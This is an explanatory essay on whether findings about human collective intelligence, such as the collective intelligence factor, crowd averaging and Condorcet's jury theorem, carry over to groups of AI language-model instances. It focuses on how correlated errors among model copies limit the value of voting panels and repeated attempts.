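# Human collective intelligence and digital AI: which lessons carry over

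## Human groups, digital AI, and what it takes for a lesson to carry over

A group shows collective intelligence when it solves problems better than any of its members could alone. Psychologists have studied it in juries and work teams, economists in firms and markets, and biologists in ant colonies and flocks of pigeons. They have learned a lot about when groups do well and badly. In the past few years, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have also begun to run language models in groups, which range from a handful of members to more than two million in one case.

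Groups of AI systems may not behave as human groups do, because AI systems differ from people in ways that matter a great deal to how a group works. An engineer can copy a trained system with everything it has learned, run as many copies as the hardware allows, pass data between them at high speed, and split or recombine systems. Some findings about human groups depend only on arithmetic or the structure of the work, and would hold for members of any kind. Others depend on people learning slowly, getting tired and being unable to observe each other's thoughts directly. Whether those findings hold for AI is an open question in each case.

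### Crowds, separate workers and groups

If a hundred people guess the length of a bridge, the average of their guesses will usually be closer to the truth than a typical guess. This effect is called the wisdom of crowds, and it doesn't require the people to meet. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish it from collective intelligence because members of a crowd judge independently and someone combines the results, whereas members of a collaborating group respond to one another and adjust as the problem changes. They concede that the literature disagrees about the boundary. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, count the crowd's average as one form of collective intelligence, alongside division of labour and cultural learning, because all three arise from a group having more senses, memory,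 processing capacity and ways to act than any member has. The choice of definition matters little as long as one keeps track of whether a gain came from averaging separate judgments or from members responding to one another.

A group can produce more simply because it has more people. Ten typists produce ten times as many pages as one, but the pages are no better. Numbers alone also help with problem solving. If ten people try a puzzle in separate rooms, the chance that at least one solves it is higher than any one person's chance, even though nobody helped anyone else. A group should therefore be judged against independent attempts, meaning the same members working apart with no messages. A team that beats its average member may still solve fewer puzzles than its members would have solved working separately.

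Psychologists use the term process loss for the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' abilities and what it does achieve. Pilgrim and colleagues list its main sources. Members have to synchronise their work, spend time and energy on messages, split the task and combine the parts, and communicate through channels with limited capacity. They may also want different things, or leave the effort to others.

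### A general factor in group performance

The best-known attempt to measure collective intelligence takes its method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, regularly finds a single "general intelligence" factor that accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation between individuals. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have such a factor. They defined this factor, *c*, as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

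They ran two studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Each member took an intelligence test at the start, and each group played checkers against a standardised computer opponent at the end. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation and the next for only 18 percent. A group's *c* score predicted its result at checkers fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), but the average intelligence of its members was not a statistically significant predictor.

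The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, had similar results, with the first factor explaining 44 percent of the variance and the next 20 percent. The final test was an architectural design task, which 63 people also did alone. Individual intelligence predicted how well those 63 people performed (0.33), but for the groups, *c* was a significant predictor and average intelligence was not.

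Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.19). It correlated somewhat better with members' social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking them to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups scored lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with fewer women also scored lower, which social sensitivity largely explained. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

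The *c* score ranks groups against other groups, so this result does not show that groups beat individuals. A group could rank high and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. The findings about eyes and turn-taking are correlations, because the researchers did not assign some groups to talk evenly and others unevenly.

The factor itself is in dispute. Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that a general factor explained too little of the variation between groups. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then gathered 14 studies covering 19 samples and found that Woolley and her affiliated co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while independent researchers had always failed partly or wholly. Rowe and colleagues also pooled the eight samples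 that included a separate test of performance, and estimated the correlation between *c* and that test at 0.26, half the figure from the checkers study. The correlation for members' average intelligence was lower, at 0.06, but that estimate came from only five samples, and about four in five of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

The original team responded the same year with its own pooled analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). They reported strong support for a general factor in 22 studies with 1,356 groups, and found that how members collaborated was its strongest predictor, ahead of individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, objected that all these studies used the team's own battery of tests. In their own experiment, with 29 groups of students, two factors fitted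 the data better than one. Members of the original team have since moved some way towards a model with several factors. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) argue from 22 studies with 1,356 groups for a hierarchy with three factors, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of people only problems with a single correct answer. Members' individual intelligence correlated with the pair's collective score at 0.65, and taking turns evenly made no difference. This undercuts the popular version of the 2010 result, that good conversation matters more than able members whatever the task, but it does not refute the result itself, because pairs are simpler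 than larger groups. Groups probably do differ in something that carries over from task to task, but its size, structure and independence from individual ability are unsettled.

### Instances, contexts and a test on two million agents

Asking the same questions about AI requires a few terms. A language model is a program that produces text, and its weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. Training sets those numbers, and copying the file that contains them copies what the model has learned. An instance is one running copy of a model. Its context is the text and other data in its input as it works, including the instructions, documents and messages so far. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and developers commonly measure the cost of a model's work in tokens too. An agent is an instance that can take actions, such as searching the web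 or running a program. A multi-agent system is several instances that exchange messages or share files to do one task.

Two instances of one model share the same weights, so they have the same general knowledge and the same gaps, but each has its own context. If only one has read a client's contract, only that one can answer questions about it. When that instance stops, what it worked out about the contract is lost unless someone has saved it to a file or kept the context.

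Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, give a formal condition for collective intelligence among such agents. Write fᵢ(x) for what agent i produces alone on problem x, and g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) for what n agents produce together under interaction structure I, that is, under whatever arrangement settles who reads and answers whom. The group is collectively intelligent when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

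so that the joint result exceeds the best that any one agent achieves alone. If the agents never read each other's output, they amount to n separate agents, however capable each may be. The condition is weaker than the baseline of independent attempts in one respect, because it compares the group with its best single member and not with everything its members might turn up separately.

Li and colleagues tested the condition on MoltBook, a social media site with over two million AI agents as users. They posed as ordinary agents and posted 2,158 very hard exam questions. Two models of the kind that commonly power the site's agents answered 7.0 and 15.7 percent of these questions correctly on their own. The site's discussions reached the right answer on only 0.14 percent, mainly because 98.4 percent of the posts drew no comments. Even on the 35 questions that did draw comments, discussion got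 8.6 percent right, while the two models alone got 14.3 and 20.0 percent.

Easier tasks showed that the main problem was a lack of replies. The researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among the comments. No outside agent replied to 93 of them, but of the 12 replies that attempted a solution, 11 were right. When the task was only to continue a count, 35 of 50 posts got no response, and just 6 of the 17 comments on the rest gave the correct next number. This is a large process loss in a group whose members were mostly able to do the work. MoltBook gives its agents no common task and no duty to answer, so we can learn little from this result about systems whose designers assign roles and route messages. But it does show that putting many capable agents in one place is not enough for collective intelligence.

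### Which differences are real today

Two lists of how digital minds differ from human ones, published twelve years apart, overlap heavily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, has a table of six properties, chosen because they grow with more computing power in a way that biological intelligence cannot match.

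| Difference from people | Bostrom's entry | Entry in Genewein and colleagues | Deployed systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Duplicability | Lossless replication | True now |
| Pooling what members learn | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experiences | True in training; at work, mostly through text and files |
| Reading and writing | (none) | Input/output speed | True now |
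| Speed of thought | Speed of elements; internal communication speed | Internal processing speed | True for many tasks, by widely varying margins |
| Size and memory | Number of elements; storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation | True now, up to the limit of the context |
| Change of hardware | (none) | Substrate independence | True between runs; moves during a run less common |
| Redesign | Editability; new modules and algorithms | (none) | Retraining is routine; faculties made to order are a prospect |
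| Uniform purpose | Goal coordination | (none) | In principle |
| Endurance | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | (none) | True as regards fatigue |

Only two of the six entries in the DeepMind table use today's systems as evidence: language models take in several books within seconds, and they have memorised large parts of the internet. Copying is also a feature of today's systems. A provider runs many instances of one set of weights at once, and elsewhere in the report Genewein and colleagues compare a future collective of millions of instances with present language models. They also expect copies to become much cheaper to run. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

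Bostrom's figures on speed are for the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. But a language model performs an enormous number of elementary operations for each token it writes, so we shouldn't expect it to think ten million times faster than a person.

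For groups, the gap between principle and practice matters most in the entry on memory. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each copy knows everything any copy learned in the last hour. Developers do something similar in training, when they combine what many parallel copies have gathered into one set of weights. Once a model is in use, its weights generally stay fixed, and instances share what they have found by writing it down. Bostrom also noted that direct transfer of memories requires standard formats and would not work between just any two machine minds. Genewein and colleagues add that a recording of someone else's experience does not always contain enough information for learning to make good decisions.

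Uniform purpose is the most speculative item. Bostrom's "copy clan", a set of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the quarrels that slow human organisations down. Whether actual copies have a common goal is a separate question.

Some differences may favour humans. Brains may use less energy for the same work than digital hardware ever will. Genewein and colleagues also relay Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication can be a benefit because it has forced people to form compact ideas of the world and of each other, which a system without that limit might never develop. They think training on human text supplies at least some of those ideas, but leave open whether it supplies enough.

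### From human groups to AI groups, premise by premise

When people argue from human groups to AI groups, the reasoning usually has the following form, though few writers set it out in full.

1. Human groups show some pattern P.
2. P arises from cause C.
3. AI groups share C.
4. So AI groups will show P.

One argument of this type is that many AIs together would be superintelligent, because human civilisation does what no single person could. Another is the warning that meetings will slow AI teams down.

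Premise 1 deserves more suspicion than it gets. Li and colleagues cite the 2010 study as having demonstrated that a single factor predicts group performance, and that this factor depends more on social sensitivity and interaction than on individual ability. Independent researchers have contested both claims for years, and applying the lesson to machines does not strengthen the shaky human evidence for it.

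Premise 2 is harder to establish than premise 1, because most research on groups shows only that two things are correlated. Suppose that evenly shared conversation makes human groups perform better. It might do so because quiet members hold facts that the others lack, or because people who feel ignored stop trying. The first reason could apply to a set of AI instances with different contexts, but the second doesn't obviously apply to them. We can't tell which reason is correct from the human data, which record only who spoke and how well the group did.

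Whether premise 3 is true can change with the engineering. A claim about what AI instances can pass to one another may hold for this year's products but not next year's, whereas the corresponding claim about people has always held.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if C is enough to produce P without other features of human life. The reverse inference, "AI groups lack C, so they will not show P", is just as risky, because it fails whenever P has another cause that AI groups do have.

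### Three human limits

For premise 2, the most useful general account of causes is *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020). It starts from three constraints on people: limited time, computation, and communication. Everything a person learns must fit into well under a million hours of experience. Each person has one brain of fixed capacity and can't transfer its contents directly to another brain.

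He derives much of what we think of as human intelligence from these limits. Limited time favours learners who need few examples, since someone who had to see thousands of tigers to learn what one looks like would not have survived long enough to learn. Limited computation favours breaking a problem into parts. Computer calculations have shown that every position of the Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and have subgoals such as finishing one side first.

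Limited communication is the human limit that matters most for groups. If people could copy experience from brain to brain, it would matter less that each life is short and each brain small. Because they can't, they teach, talk, write, specialise and found institutions such as companies and scientific journals. This produces cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations because each builds on what it inherits. Griffiths argues that machines often do not face these limits. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, which he estimates would take over 5,000 years to speak aloud, and they can copy what one system has learned straight into another. He concludes that such systems might lack teaching and language of their own, which they would need only if they had to consist of separate agents that could not copy experience from one another.

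Griffiths comes close to stating a weakness in this account when he remarks that all vertebrates share these limits. Most vertebrates have no schools, no writing and little cumulative culture, so the limits cannot be sufficient to produce these things. They may explain why a cooperative species would cooperate through teaching and language, but not why it cooperates at all. Griffiths also derives the traits from the limits by reasoning alone, without an experiment that removes a limit and tests whether the trait disappears.

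We can still sort findings about human groups by what they depend on. A task-based lesson depends on statistics or the structure of the task, whoever the members are. A member-based lesson depends on a limit or motive of human members, such as slow learning or fatigue. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026), a paper on how to study multi-agent systems, gives a task-based example in its survey of human groups: work that splits into separate parts gains from division of labour, while work that does not split needs tight coordination.

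Machines can face human limits, so this sorting does not simply divide lessons into those true of people and those true of machines. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has little power, must act on its own, and has only a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. In current multi-agent systems, two instances at work have separate contexts and communicate by text, so they are closed off from each other much as people are, and they need language for the same reason. That changes when a developer trains new weights on the record of both instances' work. Computation also remains limited in practice because every token costs money.

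### Averaging and apprenticeship

Averaging independent estimates is about as pure a task-based lesson as one can find. Let each of n members report the true value plus an error, and let the errors have an average of zero and a variance (the mean squared size of the error) of σ². The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. If the errors are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

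variance of the average = nσ² / n² = σ² / n.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe averaging as the basic advantage a group has over an individual in dealing with noise. If a single estimate of the bridge is typically off by 10 metres, the average of 25 estimates will typically be off by 2, and the average of 100 by 1. Returns diminish because halving the error takes four times as many members. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

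The derivation doesn't depend on the members being human. It applies to thermometers and AI instances under the same conditions, including that their errors be uncorrelated. The lesson therefore carries over in full, but someone has to check that the AI instances meet this condition, which copies of a single model have trouble doing.

A joiner learns the trade through a long apprenticeship, and when the joiner retires, the next one starts from nothing. A business that depends on such skill can grow only as fast as it can train people. This limit appears to come from the people themselves. Bostrom writes that each new biological brain "starts out in a helpless state", and Griffiths describes teaching as a way to make the most of a short learning time when direct copying is impossible. Neither constraint applies to a trained model. Once a set of weights contains a skill, every instance that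 runs those weights has the skill from the moment it starts, so the limit on growth doesn't carry over for that skill.

But an apprenticeship does more than pass on technique. The apprentice also learns local details, such as which supplier is unreliable and how a particular customer likes drawers to run. The master learns whether the apprentice can be trusted with expensive timber. The master also gets cheap labour, but that isn't part of learning, so it doesn't matter for the comparison with AI. A new AI instance lacks local knowledge until someone puts it in its context, but it can read in seconds what an apprentice takes months to learn. Its owner, like the master, has reason to test it before trusting it with anything valuable, but by testing one instance the owner learns something about every other instance with the same weights.

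Many lessons about human groups have several causes, only some of which apply to digital AI. Brooks's law, for example, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, both because newcomers need training and because more people have to keep each other informed. Copying an AI removes much of the need for training, but the copies still have to keep each other informed. When AI shares only some of the causes, the pattern may be weaker or appear under different conditions. How much weaker depends on how much each cause contributes in human groups, which researchers have seldom had reason to measure because the causes nearly always occur together in people.

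## Copying and independence: why many copies are not many separate judges

Copying removes one limit on the size of a group, but more members improve a group's judgment only if their errors differ. The formula σ²/n for the variance of an average assumes uncorrelated errors, and the classic result on voting has a similar condition. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. Each of its n members (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

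P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises as members join and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0. Members who are each right 60 percent of the time are right about 65 percent of the time in a vote of three, and about 98 percent of the time in a vote of 101.

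Like the averaging formula, the theorem holds for members of any kind. Panels of language models vote on the quality of other models' work, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces their growing use to the theorem's logic.

### A vote among copies

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random, so two copies with identical contexts can give different answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy of a model gets it right 40 percent of the time. Once the question and context are fixed, the copies' random draws are independent, so Condorcet's formula applies. A majority vote of 101 copies is then right about 2 percent of the time.

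If the mistaken copies were scattered among many wrong answers, the 40 percent that were right could be the largest group and win. Either way, the vote finds the answer the model gives most often, and adding copies makes that answer easier to identify without making it more likely to be true.

A vote can also do worse than one copy even when the average copy is better than chance. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions in a test and 40 percent of the time on the other half. One copy scores 60 percent. A vote of 101 copies gets nearly all of the first half right but only about 2 percent of the second, so it scores 51 percent. The copies' errors are independent on each question but correlated across the test. If one copy gets a question wrong, that question is probably from the harder half, and the chance that a second copy also gets it wrong rises from 40 to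 50 percent.

### Effective group size

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far members err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. To see what it does to an average, let each of n members have an error with variance σ², and let every pair of members have the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ², one for each member, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

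variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

A group of m independent members would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective group size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the same derivation for votes that are either right or wrong, where σ² is p(1 − p).

If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, 100 members count as about 2 independent ones. If it is 0.1, they count as about 9. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so even a million members with a correlation of 0.1 count as no more than 10. The average of 100 guesses at the length of the bridge is off by about 1 metre when errors are uncorrelated, 3.3 metres at a correlation of 0.1, and 7.1 metres at 0.5.

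Effective size describes the precision of an average, so it can mislead when applied to votes. In the test with an easy half and a hard half, the correlation between copies is one sixth, so 101 copies count as almost six independent members. Pooling votes would make six independent members with 60 percent accuracy more accurate as a group, but it made the copies less accurate. According to *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, theorists have worked on jury theorems for correlated votes for decades, at least since Ladha.

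### How correlated AI models are

Copies of one model are the extreme case, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

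Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. There are no comparable figures for people, who would also be drawn to a tempting wrong option.

Kohli's study measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer. Over 1,000 items the average error correlation, ρ, was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent.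 In a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority vote was right on about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may come from a way of reading English common to the models but not to the annotators. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

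Larger panels do not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on the same kind of task and found that it was worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes when measured by right-or-wrong errors. Measured by how closely it reproduced the full spread of human answers, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt and found about 2.6 effective votes. Its panel beat every individual judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful.

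The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which would make the three equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who answer "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

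### How correlated people are

People's errors are correlated too, because they read the same newspapers and attend the same schools, so it would be wrong to compare AI models with a human crowd whose members err independently. Published estimates of correlation between people vary widely. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of members of human crowds. An article from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, puts the average correlation between managers' sales forecasts at 0.6. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile.

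The expert figures measure the correlation between judgments, not between errors, and the two can differ greatly. For example, two doctors who are always right have perfectly correlated judgments but make no errors. Comparing 0.79 for doctors with 0.39 for language models therefore doesn't show that the doctors are more redundant.

Kohli has the closest thing to a fair comparison, because people and models labelled the same items. On three language tasks, ten human labels per item counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5. Inverting the formula for independent votes gives a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models. The human correlation may be too low. Kohli drew the labels from a pool without tracking who gave them, which hides any tendency of particular people to err together. The same annotators also defined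 the right answer, so a misreading shared by most of them would count as correct. The gap is wide enough that I expect some of it would remain in a better comparison with ordinary annotators, but the result could be different for trained specialists.

A correlated group can still perform well if its members are good. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an earlier study in which the pooled forecasts of 12 models matched those of a crowd of 925 people. Douven points out that the study did not establish why pooling helped.

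### Diverse groups and the ablest individuals

Independence matters for problem solving as well as for voting. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) proved a theorem that many people now cite as "diversity trumps ability". They model a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value. An agent starts at some solution and moves to better ones until it is stuck, and then another member of the group continues from that point. They assume that

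- no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best, some agent in the pool can find an improvement;
- one agent has a higher average score than all others.

If enough agents are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, a random group of suitable size will outperform an equally large group of the highest-scoring agents in the draw.

The proof relies on a very large draw of agents. The single best agent turns up many times in the draw, so the top-scoring group consists entirely of copies of it, which all get stuck in the same places. A large random group, however, contains nearly every kind of agent, and by the second assumption one of them can always make progress.

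The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is almost trivial. Its second assumption all but guarantees that a varied group will succeed, and the group it is compared with consists of clones of one person. A committee of the most able people is never made up of clones, so she argued that the theorem doesn't support claims about real organisations. I think she is right about people, but her objection is much weaker for AI, because running the top-ranked model a thousand times produces the group of clones in the proof.

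The theorem's agents always make the same move from the same place, whereas AI copies that sample at random may make different moves, so one copy may make progress where another got stuck. The的second assumption also may not hold for the available models. If they all fail on the same problems, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they often do, a mixed group gets stuck too. The theorem also leaves out the drawbacks of diversity. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on networks of people and machines, concludes that diversity helps up to a point, after which further differences mainly add friction.

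When all members of a group share the same weights, they can differ only by chance or because of what each has in its context. The lesson from human groups therefore applies as a warning against counting them as separate judges.

### How far the remedies lower correlation

The simplest way developers try to make AI groups more diverse is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's random draws more varied. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, its copies have a correlation of 1. At a higher temperature their answers differ and the correlation falls, but the new differences are noise, which voting removes. Voting helps when a single attempt at a long problem is likely to contain a random slip, since most of the other attempts will not contain the same one, but it does not help against an error that the model makes most of the time.

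Kohli tested several settings on the nine judges, and *SynthAVE* compared judges within and across model families:

| What changed | Study | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.5 | Kohli | 0.391 → 0.393 |
| Question reworded | Kohli | 0.391 → 0.394 |
| Answer labels in reverse order | Kohli | 0.391 → 0.399 |
| Step-by-step reasoning added | Kohli | 0.391 → 0.456 |
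| Same family → different families | Kohli | 0.436 → 0.389 |
| Same family → different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 → 0.34 |

In the first four rows, Kohli made the same change for all nine judges at once, so these rows don't show what happens when each judge gets a different prompt. Li, Yu and Li came closer to testing that by reordering the answer options for one judge at a time. Many answers changed, but in 37 of 91 cases the judge's errors became more like the rest of the panel's.

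Changing the model family helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. In the *SynthAVE* panel, the drop in correlation from 0.53 to 0.34 would raise the ceiling on effective size from 1.9 to 2.9. Even using a different type of system may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" from other vendors and found that the two types still made correlated errors on most panels.

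Another common remedy is to give each copy a different persona, such as a cautious engineer or a poet. The evidence here concerns open-ended writing, which has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 such requests 50 times, then scored how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, the most common reply compared it to a river.

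Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a proper baseline. Two responses to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, with a median similarity of about 0.7. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, and people might also choose the river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. However, some excess similarity remained after their correction, and 80 percent of the 750 responses in their own sample mentioned a river.

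Telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the texts much more varied by numerical measures. Among responses with an identifiable main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Personas seem to change the wording more than the ideas. However, this experiment didn't measure errors, and personas might help more on questions where a different point of view is useful.

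Of the ways to make copies' errors more independent, giving them different evidence has the strongest theoretical case. Suppose a copy's error is the sum of two unrelated parts, one caused by the shared weights, with variance W, and one caused by the document it has read, with variance D. If n copies all read the same document, the variance of their average is W + D. If each reads a different document with its own independent faults, it is W + D/n. Reading more widely can therefore remove most of the error from the documents but none of the error from the weights. The same reasoning applies to giving copies different tools, such as a calculator for one and a search engine for another. Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for groups that lack such differences, and argues that adding agents to a debate helps little unless they have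 independent models, tools or evidence.

Choosing panel members that make different errors also helps. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges in their pool and replaced one or two of them with weaker models that made different errors. One measure of the panel's effective size, based on how varied the errors were, rose by 25 to 56 percent, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

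For a group of AI models, people may be the most different members available. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that are easy for people, models tended to do better on the types of question that people found harder, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. But the questions were meant to make models fail, so they probably exaggerate the contrast.

The most favourable evidence for mixing models comes from mathematics. Ning Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model gave to each of 30 competition problems. A vote among the 12 answers picked the right one on 11 problems. A vote by four models from different families picked it on 17, which was every problem where any of the attempts was right. On graduate-level science questions, the mixed panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been chance.

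How can this fit with Kohli's panel, which gained almost nothing? The difference probably lies in how many wrong answers are available. Kohli's judges had at most three options, so mistaken judges could easily land on the same one. The answer to a competition problem is a number, and models that fail tend to produce different wrong numbers. Liu's formula for the chance that all M members agree on one wrong answer separates the two effects:

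sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where p is a member's chance of being right on a given problem, E is the average over problems, and s is the chance that a mistaken member picks the common wrong answer. The second factor is large when all members fail on the same problems, but a small s can still keep the product near zero. Liu measured a rate of zero on the competition problems, 3 percent on the science questions and 14 percent on a general-knowledge test with ten options.

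### Many tries and one checker

Voting is the wrong method for some tasks. If someone can recognise a right answer on sight, a group needs only one member to find it. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is called pass@n. For a question on which each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each copy independently has a 40 percent chance of being right, ten copies produce at least one right answer 99.4 percent of the time, although a majority vote of 101 copies on a two-option question is right only 2 percent of the time. If each copy has a 1 percent chance, 300 copies have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one right answer. The arithmetic is the same for people working on a puzzle in separate rooms, but hiring 300 people for one puzzle is rarely practical. This lesson about groups comes from the nature of the task, and it is more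 useful for AI because copying a model is cheap.

Random variation between attempts adds little to a vote, but it is valuable when one good attempt is enough. A model that compares time to a river four times out of five will eventually produce something else.

Correlation still matters because it limits how much extra attempts help. Suppose two models both score 40 percent on a test with one attempt per question. The first has a 40 percent chance on every question, while the second always solves the same 40 percent of the questions and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per question and a perfect checker, the first model scores about 99 percent and the second still scores 40. More copies of a model don't help with questions that its weights give it no chance of answering.

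*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best was right on 90.5 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, because models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, which is the most that a checker choosing among their answers could reach. That figure is weak evidence of ability, though, because on a test with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one about 99 percent of the time. Pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of n attempts gets right, measures ability only where guessing is unlikely to succeed, as with a long proof or a working program.

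Those tasks also tend to have good checkers. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests. Nobody has such a test for legal advice or a five-year forecast, and another copy of the model is a poor substitute. When Ning Liu had a model score its own 12 attempts at each of the 30 competition problems, it chose the right answer on 9, two fewer than the simple vote.

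Even a good checker can fail when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. Among 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. Running a million attempts leaves that ratio unchanged, so at that point it is better to spend money on improving the checker than on running more copies.

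## Copying what has been learned: teaching, training and cumulative culture

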